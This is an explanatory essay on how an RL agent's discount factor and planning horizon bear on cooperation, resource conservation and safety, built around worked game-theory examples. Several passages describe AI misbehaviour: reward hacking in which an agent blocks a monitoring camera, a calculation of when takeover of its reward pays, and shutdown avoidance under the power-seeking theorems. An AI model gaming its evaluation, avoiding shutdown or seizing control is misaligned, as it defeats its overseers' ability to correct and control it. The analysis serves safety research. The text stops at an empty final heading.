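# How an agent's planning horizon affects cooperation and safety

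## What a planning horizon is and how it is set

A planning horizon is how far into the future an agent looks when it chooses what to do. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, compares dogs with people. A dog comes when called because a reward follows, but it plausibly does nothing for the sake of a goal some months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year. Artificial agents also differ in how far ahead they look, and the engineer who builds a learning agent chooses how heavily later rewards count. That choice affects whether the agent cooperates with others, exploits them, colludes with them or cheats on its own evaluation. Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Some of the disagreement is substantive, and some arises because this literature uses "horizon" for at least five different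 quantities.

### The agent and its return

Most of the relevant work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats it as a general framework for making a sequence of decisions whose consequences are delayed and uncertain. The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

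But more reward over what period? Simply adding up all future reward causes trouble. If the interaction never ends, the sum can be infinite, and even where it is finite it comes out the same whether the rewards arrive early or late, as Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out. The standard remedy is to shrink each reward according to its delay. The discounted return from step t is

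Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value.

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can take a reward of 1 now or start on a path that yields a reward of 5 ten steps later. The later reward is currently worth 5γ¹⁰. If γ = 0.9, that is 1.74, so the agent waits. If γ = 0.8, it is only 0.54, so the agent takes the immediate reward. Changing γ alone therefore reverses the agent's choice, even though the environment and rewards stay the same. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and values only the immediate reward.

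The return also has a recursive form, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, which adds the present reward to γ times the return from the next step on. Many learning algorithms estimate how much return follows each action, and they use this recursion to pass the value of a late reward back, step by step, to the earlier actions that made it possible.

Formally, γ is part of the definition of the problem. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) observes that in practice its size also affects how stably an algorithm learns, and that engineers have come to tune it like any other training setting. A published experiment may therefore use a γ of 0.99 because it made training work, without anyone having considered how patient the agent should be.

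### Effective horizon

If every reward is 1, the discounted return adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the usual rule of thumb for the effective horizon, which is how many steps ahead rewards still count noticeably. The horizon is about 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so small changes in γ near 1 change it a great deal. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and under 0.01% at γ = 0.9.

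The rule of thumb is one of several conventions, which give rather different numbers for the same agent. Hutter calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon and reserves "effective horizon" for the delay beyond which only half of the total weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the cut-off vary. Its ε-effective horizon is the shortest one that covers all but a share ε of the weight, which under ordinary discounting is log ε / log γ steps, rounded up. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the same quantity as how far ahead an agent can plan while still taking a proportion 1−ε of the available return into account.

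| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps covering half the weight | Steps covering 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 90% |

Rewards beyond an agent's effective horizon can still affect its choices. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away can outweigh an immediate one if it is about 38,000 times as large, so a "short-sighted" agent of this kind can still pursue a distant reward that is large enough. Hutter remarks that for any horizon, one can find a task that needs a longer one, and that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

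### Five things called a horizon

The effective horizon describes how an agent's objective weights the future. Experiments on cooperation and safety often vary something else.

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps whose rewards training credits to an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) varies it in a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Training credits the blocking move with the extra point it makes possible only if the optimisation horizon is long enough, and a horizon of one step is too short. A one-step horizon is equivalent to a discount factor of γ = 0. Longer horizons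 differ from discounting because a horizon of ten steps ignores every reward after the tenth step, whereas γ = 0.9 gives later rewards gradually less weight.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent simulates when it chooses an action. A chess program has a fixed planning depth if it searches a set number of moves ahead and then scores the resulting position with a heuristic. A fixed depth can make an agent put off a reward forever, as Hutter shows with a toy problem. An agent can wait or cash in, but it can cash in only once. Cashing in at cycle k gives a reward of (k−1)/k, which rises towards 1. An agent that looks two cycles ahead always finds that cashing in next cycle beats cashing in now, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.9 does cash in, because it values later rewards less. Maximizing its discounted reward leads it to cash in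 at cycle 4 for a reward of 0.75. With γ = 0.999, it waits until cycle 32 and gets about 0.97.

An agent can also have no planning depth and still give weight to distant rewards. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents that simulate nothing when they act. Apart from some random exploration, each agent takes the action with the highest learned estimate of return. Those estimates use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 by default, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

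The same experiments illustrate task length, which is how much work or how many steps a task takes, regardless of what the agent learned to value. Each episode ran for 1,000 steps, ten times the effective horizon. At the first step, a reward on the last step has less than 0.005% of the weight of an immediate reward of the same size. It would be a mistake to call these agents "long-horizon" because their episodes were long. The same mistake is easy to make with current language-model agents, whose tasks have grown longer, though this doesn't show anything about their objectives.

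In a repeated game, the continuation probability δ is the chance that the interaction goes on for another round. If an experimenter ends the game after each round with probability 0.1, δ is 0.9.

The goal horizon is how far ahead the outcomes are that a trained agent actually acts to bring about. The other four are settings that someone can read off a training script or a game's rules, but the goal horizon has to be inferred from behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that policies can work over longer stretches than their training optimised. Their example is language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and still produce coherent paragraphs. Much of the safety argument depends on how wide the gap between training horizon and goal horizon can become, which is an empirical question.

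| Sense of "horizon" | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation horizon | Later steps whose rewards training credits to an action | One step or many in the camera grid world |
| Planning depth | Steps simulated before acting | A chess program searching a fixed number of moves |
| Continuation probability (δ) | Chance of another round | A repeated game that stops with probability 0.1 after each round |
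| Task length | Steps or work that a task takes | An episode of 1,000 steps |
| Goal horizon | Distance of the outcomes an agent acts to bring about | A text that hangs together over paragraphs, from a model trained on single tokens |

### Why a chance of stopping works like a discount

Take a repeated game with continuation probability δ. The present round takes place for certain, the next one with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and the round k steps ahead with probability δᵏ. A player who wants the highest expected total must multiply each round's payoff by the chance that the round happens at all. The expected total is therefore

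r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

which is the discounted return with δ in place of γ. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), the same expression as the effective horizon. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, "Mathematically, it makes little difference" which of the two readings one adopts. If a player both discounts and faces a chance of stopping, the factors multiply: γ = 0.99 with δ = 0.9 gives 0.891, or an effective horizon of about nine rounds.

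The equivalence also holds when the chance of stopping is not constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that, for episodes of random length, the right weight on step h is the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. If the length is fixed and known, the weight is 1 through the last step and 0 after it. Conversely, Fedus and colleagues argue that an agent that discounts exponentially behaves as if it faced a known, constant risk λ of being cut off at any moment, with γ = e^(−λ), so a higher λ corresponds to a more short-sighted agent.

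The two readings agree provided that the player maximises its expected total and is indifferent to risk. A person or a language model that reads "this game continues with probability 0.9" in its instructions may not calculate this way, so results about δ from such experiments do not automatically apply to agents trained with γ = 0.9.

Discounting need not be exponential. Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+kt), which Fedus and colleagues say fits people and animals better. Under this form, preferences can reverse over time. For example, someone might take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow but prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. Some schemes make an agent more far-sighted as it ages. Under Hutter's power discount, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the number of cycles the agent has lived through.

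### Cooperation, exploitation and reward hacking

The standard model for studying cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each may confess or keep silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both keep silent. In the abstract game, silence is "cooperate" and confession is "defect". There are four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which the documentation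 page *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma* gives as the defaults in the Axelrod software library.

| Your move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for partner | 0 for you, 5 for partner |
| Defect | 5 for you, 0 for partner | 1 for you, 1 for partner |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

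The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of a family of games called social dilemmas, in which each agent has a reason to defect although all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation is conduct that leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, and defection is departing from it for private gain. Exploitation is defecting against a partner who cooperates, which here gives one side 5 and the other 0. Leibo and colleagues require that mutual cooperation be better for an agent than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). There must also be at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In richer environments, no single move counts as cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies, for example by how often an agent fires a beam that removes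 its rival from the game.

The planning horizon matters when a game is repeated, because a partner can retaliate in later rounds against a player who defects now. At δ = 0, only the current round counts, so defecting is still the better choice. At δ = 0.9, unbroken mutual cooperation has an expected value of 30 and unbroken mutual defection 10, so a player has something to lose by defecting, and cooperation can be the better choice once δ is above a certain threshold. But if both players know the number of rounds in advance, they have reason to defect throughout, however long the game is. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. The next-to-last round then can't influence the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, people in practice play long games of fixed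 length much as they play games of open length, except in the final few rounds.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. It concerns an agent's relation to its designer, so it can happen without a second player. Farquhar and colleagues separate single-step hacks, such as a chatbot telling a user what they want to hear, from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice is a multi-step hack.

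The patient cooperator and the camera-blocker both accept a loss now for a gain later. The cooperator gives up 2 points this round (the difference between 5 and 3) to keep a profitable relationship going, and the camera-blocker loses 0.01 points on each of a few steps to earn a second point later. A higher γ makes both choices more attractive.

There are three views on how an agent's planning horizon affects safety. One is that far-sighted agents are safer, because an agent that stands to lose future cooperation has a reason to behave well now. Another is that short-sighted agents are safer, because an agent whose training never credits an action with later rewards gains nothing by preparing a deception or tampering with its evaluation. The third is that a longer horizon can help or harm, depending on the game, the other players, the reward and what the agent has learned to pursue.

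## The case for far-sighted agents

Many harmful actions benefit the agent immediately but hurt it later. A fisher who empties a lake has a large catch this year and nothing afterwards, and a website that runs clickbait gets clicks today but loses readers over the following months. Unlike an agent that ignores the later loss, an agent that gives it nearly full weight has a reason to hold back, even if it cares about nobody else. Its future reward depends on partners who are still willing to cooperate, resources that still yield something and its own ability to carry on. On this view, far-sighted agents are safer because self-interest gives them a reason to look after what they will need. For simple games, one can calculate how far-sighted they have to be for this to hold.

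### Keeping a partner

Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose the partner plays grim trigger. It cooperates until the other player defects once, and then it defects forever. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out when cooperating with such a partner pays. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1−γ). A player who defects now earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + γP/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

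R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and solving for γ gives

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P),

which is 2/4 = 1/2 for the standard payoffs. At γ = 0.4, defecting is worth 5.67 and cooperating 5. At γ = 0.6, defecting is worth 6.5 and cooperating 7.5. The partner also has reason to carry out its threat, because once both players expect defection, cooperating alone only loses points. Two players who both use grim trigger are then in equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so below γ = 1/2 no strategy can sustain constant mutual cooperation.

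Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it punishes one defection with one defection, which makes it a weaker deterrent. A player can defect for 5 points, cooperate in the next round and get 0 points as punishment, then start again. This alternation is worth (T + γS)/(1−γ²), and steady cooperation is at least as good only if γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3.

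| γ | Always cooperate with tit-for-tat | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

So when γ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the same agent would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner and exploit a tit-for-tat partner. Garrido-Merchán argues that if agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the experimenter has found the game's threshold and learned little about the learning algorithm.

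These thresholds describe players who already know the best response. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask when agents that learn by trial and error would stay with a cooperative strategy once they are close to it. They prove that a set of strategies is stable under two common kinds of reinforcement learning if every action it prescribes is strictly the best one for the agent that takes it. In their game, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Grim trigger requires γ > c/b, the same threshold the formula above gives for those payoffs.

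Learners also explore by sometimes acting at random, and under grim trigger one accidental defection ends the cooperation. Geng and colleagues find that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is rare. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift is more robust. It cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise, so after an accident, a pair using it defects together for one round and then resumes cooperating. It requires more patient agents, with γ > c/(b−c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. Tit-for-tat isn't stable at any γ in this analysis. A patient agent that faces it learns to cooperate unconditionally, which a defector can then exploit.

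Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on reputation instead. Suppose agents cooperate only with partners in good standing and can see a partner's standing with probability q. Geng and colleagues show that cooperation is then stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent whose record is visible half the time must have γ above 2/3. If its record is visible less than a third of the time, no discount factor is high enough, because too few future partners will find out how it behaved.

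### A known last round

All of this assumes that the players don't know when the game will end. If both know the number of rounds, reasoning backward from the last round (backward induction) rules out cooperation in every round at any discount factor, including γ = 1.

In a game of 100 rounds, even a player with γ = 1 has no future cooperation to protect, because backward induction rules out cooperation in every round. Defecting against grim trigger in the first round gains 2 points. It would lose 198 points, 2 for each remaining round, only if the partner would otherwise have cooperated in rounds 2 to 100.

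This matters because engineers often train agents in episodes of fixed length. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, raise the problem for a competition to design negotiation rules for simulated countries facing climate change. They suggest drawing the episode length at random, for example from a geometric distribution, in which every round has the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 2%, the continuation probability is δ = 0.98 and episodes last 50 rounds on average. For an agent that doesn't discount future rewards, this δ is far above both thresholds.

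How much a fixed length harms cooperation in practice depends on what the agents observe and how far they reason. An agent that sees only the previous round's moves cannot tell the last round from any other, so it can't wait until the end to defect. Agents that know the round number but reason only one step back will cooperate until round 100 and then defect, so each loses 2 points out of 300. Cooperation collapses completely only if both players follow the argument back to the first round and expect each other to do the same. The collapse also requires that the one-round game have only one equilibrium, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does. If there are several, players can still reward or punish each other in the last round by choosing among them.

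### Why patience does not settle the outcome

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. The general result is the folk theorem, which Garrido-Merchán gives in Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's 1986 version. It applies to repeated games with no known end in which every player sees every move. Under some technical conditions, if γ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for any set of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on it.

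In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who always defects can hold a player to 1 point per round, but no lower. The theorem therefore covers an average of 3 points each, but also 4.3 points for one player and 1.01 for the other. The unequal result occurs when one player defects in roughly two rounds out of three while the other always cooperates. The exploited player accepts this partly because it is patient enough to care about the long-term loss if it rebelled and the partner punished it forever, leaving it with only 1 point per round.

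Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every γ, since a player loses by cooperating with a partner that always defects. An agent whose policy ignores past moves cannot punish defection, so two such agents can sustain only defection, however patient they are. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. Patience is therefore a precondition for cooperation, but something else has to determine which of the possible outcomes the agents reach.

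### Keeping a resource

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has a resource to itself. Suppose a fisher can take all 10 fish in a lake now, or take 1 fish a year forever, starting this year. Together, the yearly catches are worth 1/(1−γ) fish now, so conserving the lake is at least as good if γ ≥ 0.9. At γ = 0.8, they are worth only 5 fish, so the fisher empties the lake. At γ = 0.95, they are worth 20, so the fisher conserves it. The threshold depends on how fast the fish breed. A lake that yields 2 fish a year is worth conserving if γ is at least 0.8, while one that yields a fish every ten years is worth conserving only if γ is at least about 0.99.

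If there is a 10% chance each year that another fisher empties the lake, a fisher with γ = 0.95 has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The yearly catch is now worth 6.9 fish, so the patient fisher takes all 10. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that a higher risk of extinction makes a society discount the future more, which weakens its incentive to invest in reducing that risk, and that people cannot offset this by having children who would outlive them.

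*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which the agents' own conduct determines the risk. It starts from a public goods game, in which contributions benefit everyone but each actor does best by letting the others contribute, and adds an environment that can collapse and recover. The actors' choices affect the probability of moving between environmental states. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the actors represent cities, states or unions of states, and contributing represents policies such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss's textbook chapter on this kind of game, the actors respond only to the current state of the environment. They don't need to remember or punish defectors, because the environment's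 decline takes the place of retaliation.

Barfuss and colleagues find that if collapse is severe enough and distant enough, a higher discount factor changes what kind of game the actors face. When the actors care little about the future, the game is a tragedy of the commons, in which defecting is better whatever the others do. When they care more, it becomes a coordination game, in which each actor does better by doing what the others do. When they care more still, it can become a "comedy of the commons", in which cooperating is better whatever the others do.

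A simplified example with two actors and made-up numbers reproduces this sequence. In each round while the environment is healthy, an actor who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3. Each defector adds 5 percentage points to the chance of collapse before the next round, and after a collapse both actors lose 10 in every later round. Each actor chooses one action and repeats it until a collapse. The table gives one actor's discounted total.

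| γ | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Cooperates alone | Both defect | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | −2.9 | −1.8 | Tragedy |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | −6.5 | −6.3 | Coordination |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | −10.3 | −37.9 | −47.4 | Comedy |

The distance of the collapse matters because even impatient actors will act to avoid an imminent one. If each defector added 50 percentage points to the risk instead of 5, cooperating would already be the better choice at γ = 0.5, whatever the other actor did. Severity matters because even very patient actors may defect if they would lose too little in a collapse. If the actors received 0 after a collapse instead of losing 10, an actor whose partner defects would do better to defect too, at every γ. The game would therefore never become a comedy, although mutual cooperation could still be an equilibrium for very patient actors.

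Barfuss and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which even strong concern for the future does not turn the tragedy into a comedy. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the more actors there are, the more severe the collapse has to be before they cooperate. For large groups, the severity required per actor approaches a fixed value. That value does not depend on how much the public good multiplies contributions, a factor that researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma.

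Geng and colleagues find a similar pattern in a different model. Their environment has a productive state, in which cooperating gives the partner a benefit b_A, and a degraded state, in which it gives only b_B. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Cooperation in both states is stable if the discount factor γ is greater than c/(b_A − b_B). With c = 1, b_A = 4 and b_B = 2, this threshold is 1/2. If b_B is 3.5 instead, the threshold is 2, which no discount factor can reach, because the agents lose too little when the environment degrades.

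Both results concern idealised learners. In his part of *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), Barfuss describes agents in such models as learning as if they had a perfect model of the current environment, including the other agents' current behaviour. Real learners have to estimate this from limited experience while the other agents are also changing. The models show that patience can make cooperation the better choice, but not whether agents with noisy estimates would discover that.

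### Avoiding ruin

An agent can also lose its future by running out of money. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents with a budget that rises or falls with their rewards. An agent whose budget reaches zero has to stop. The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the agent maximises its total undiscounted reward. Since the budget can't fall below zero, an agent with $1 that loses $10 pays only $1 of it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability.

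One of their examples is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin pays $10 or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. An agent with $1 and one round to play should still flip the golden coin. That leaves it with either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, while the silver coin leaves it with $2. With more rounds, bankruptcy costs the agent more. The table gives its expected final budget if it plays optimally after the first flip.

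| Rounds to play | Silver coin first | Golden coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

A human owner who had to cover the whole loss would always want the silver coin. The long-horizon agent happens to choose it, while the short-horizon agent gambles with the owner's money.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this. An agent with a small budget and few steps left picks the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. If it has many steps left instead, it tends to pick the action most likely to keep it going, even if another has a higher expected reward. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward, whatever the horizon.

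They also estimate how much longer the horizon must become before a safer action replaces a risky one. Each extra step is worth something only to an agent that survives to use it, so each one favours the safer action a little. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to

v / β,

where v is the value of the agent's current position and β is the difference between the two actions' chances of surviving the next step. If the safer action is only slightly safer, β is small and the horizon has to grow a great deal. When β is ten times smaller, the agent needs about ten times as many extra steps. In one set of optimal policies that they plot, the risky action disappears only somewhere between T = 100 and T = 200. Making an agent somewhat more far-sighted may therefore change nothing. The estimate is approximate, and the model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an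 agent that plans perfectly.

A long horizon can also make an agent too cautious. In another of their examples, an AI assistant's budget is its user's goodwill, and the user leaves when it runs out. A moderately detailed answer earns 7 points on average, while a vague request for more information always earns 1. When goodwill is low and the horizon is long, the assistant keeps asking for more information to build up goodwill slowly, even though an answer would serve the user better.

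Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the coin game on five language models from 2024 and 2025, telling each that it had $1 and should maximise expected returns. All five chose the silver coin for a ten-round game. For a three-round game, the three models trained to reason at length chose the golden coin if the prompt encouraged them to think, and the silver coin if it told them to answer quickly. The other two chose silver. The experiment varied the length of the game in the prompt but left the models' training unchanged. The golden coin is the correct answer to the three-round question, so the result shows that these models could solve the problem but is little evidence of what they would gamble on unprompted. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an illustration without statistical weight.

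### Whose reward the harm reduces

These arguments hold only if the long-run harm lowers the agent's own reward. If a fisher can move on to the next lake, even γ = 0.999 gives no reason to conserve this one for the village that depends on it. The agent also has to include a distant collapse in its estimate of its reward. Barfuss and colleagues suggest this helps explain why polarised beliefs about climate change threaten global agreements, since actors who expect little damage face a different game from those who expect a great deal.

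Adding a penalty doesn't always fix this. If the designer of the coin game raised the golden coin's loss from $10 to $1,000, an agent with $1 would still lose only $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead reward the outcomes of a safe action until the agent prefers it, but this is guaranteed to work only if none of those outcomes could also result from the risky action.

In the climate simulator that Jiralerspong and Gidel examined, simulated countries earn reward only from consumption, which leaves out much of what the designers care about. Over 10,000 training episodes without negotiation, the countries' reward rose from 105 to 165, while economic output fell by a fifth and the temperature rise stayed at about 4.5 degrees. Jiralerspong and Gidel did not vary the discount factor, so these results don't show how patience affects the outcome. But a country that values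 future consumption has reason to limit warming only to the extent that warming reduces its own consumption.

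## The case for short-sighted agents

An agent that values the future will avoid overfishing a lake because it will need fish next year. Valuing the future also gives it a reason to keep itself running, keep its choices open and keep receiving reward, even against its owner's wishes. The case for short-sighted agents is that they place no value on power they could use only later.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an extreme case in which an agent takes over the world, neutralises anyone who might interfere, and sets its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. They argue that this is the correct behaviour for an agent that maximises reward.

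Whether an agent gains more from a takeover than from doing its job depends on its discount factor, γ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its job, out of a possible 1. Seizing control of the reward takes 50 steps, during which it gets nothing, and afterwards it gets 1 per step forever. The job is worth 0.6/(1−γ) and the takeover γ⁵⁰/(1−γ), so the takeover is worth more if γ⁵⁰ > 0.6, which requires γ above about 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the job is worth 6 and the takeover 0.05. At γ = 0.999, the job is worth 600 and the takeover 951. A risk of failure raises the threshold. If the attempt succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, γ has to be above about 0.997. If it succeeds less than 60% of the time, the job is worth more at every discount factor.

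### A choice between shutdown and a hub

Avoiding shutdown is a milder form of the same behaviour, and it is simple enough to calculate exactly. In this example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first shuts it down, leaving it in a single final state forever. The second takes it to a hub, where it picks one of three other final states and stays there. Each state gives a fixed reward per step. Because we don't know what the agent values, we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

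Let s be the reward of the shutdown state, h the reward of the hub and m the highest of the three other rewards. Shutting down is worth s/(1−γ), and going to the hub is worth h + γm/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that avoiding shutdown is better if

s < (1−γ)h + γm.

Since s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range equals the number itself. The overall chance is therefore the average of the right-hand side. One uniform draw averages 1/2 and the highest of three averages 3/4, which gives

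(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is thus 50% at γ = 0 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. More options behind the hub strengthen the effect, because the highest of n draws averages n/(n+1).

| γ | 3 final states behind the hub | 9 final states | 99 final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 70% | 74.5% |
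| 0.9 | 72.5% | 86% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

A myopic agent compares only the shutdown state with the hub, so the number of options behind the hub makes no difference to it. It still avoids shutdown half the time, and options one step away do affect its choice. If it could enter any of the three final states directly, it would avoid shutdown 75% of the time even at γ = 0, because the best of three immediate rewards usually beats a single one.

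Distance also matters at less extreme discount factors. If the agent has to cross k states before the choice, the probability becomes 1/2 + γᵏ/4. With ten states, it is 58.7% at γ = 0.9 and 72.6% at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ therefore mainly reduces the influence of options beyond the agent's effective horizon.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind for environments with a finite number of states. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

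POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here, s is a state, V\* is the best policy's discounted return from s under one reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average.

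In the example above, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 and the hub has a POWER of 3/4 for every γ. But a myopic agent is no more likely to choose the hub than to shut down, so an action can lead to more power without being more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a case where this happens even at γ = 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions.

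The theorems are about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible reassignments support the claim as contradict it.

Two of the results hold at every γ from 0 to 1. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. And if one action leads to options that include a copy of those another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either set of options by a third route, the first action is optimal at least as often. At γ = 0, the comparison can be a tie.

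The copy has to match step by step, however, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy. The hub example fails it because an agent that shuts down gets the final state's reward from the next step onwards, while an agent that goes to the hub spends a step there first. Without a match, the conclusion can be false. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the five states after the first choice have rewards of 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 in some order. There are 20 ways to pick the rewards of the shutdown state and the hub, and shutdown is better in 11 of them. With γ close enough to 1, it is better in only 5.

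The theorem about shutdown avoids this difficulty by setting γ to 1. The agent then maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so the steps it takes to reach a good state no longer count. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, such an agent will not end up in any given state forever if it has several to choose from. An agent that enters a shutdown state can never leave it, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

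| Claim | Discount factors it covers |
|---|---|
| A state with a matching copy of another's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions | All |
| An action that keeps such options open is optimal at least as often | All |
| Agents tend to avoid shutdown when other lasting states are available | γ = 1 |
| An action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 still does so | γ close enough to 1 |
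| Agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others | γ near 1, as a conjecture |

The fourth claim follows because POWER changes continuously with γ. The claim doesn't establish which action is optimal for γ slightly below 1, which Turner and colleagues leave to future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), lists results on how incentives carry over from one discount factor to another among its contributions.

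### From optimal policies to trained agents

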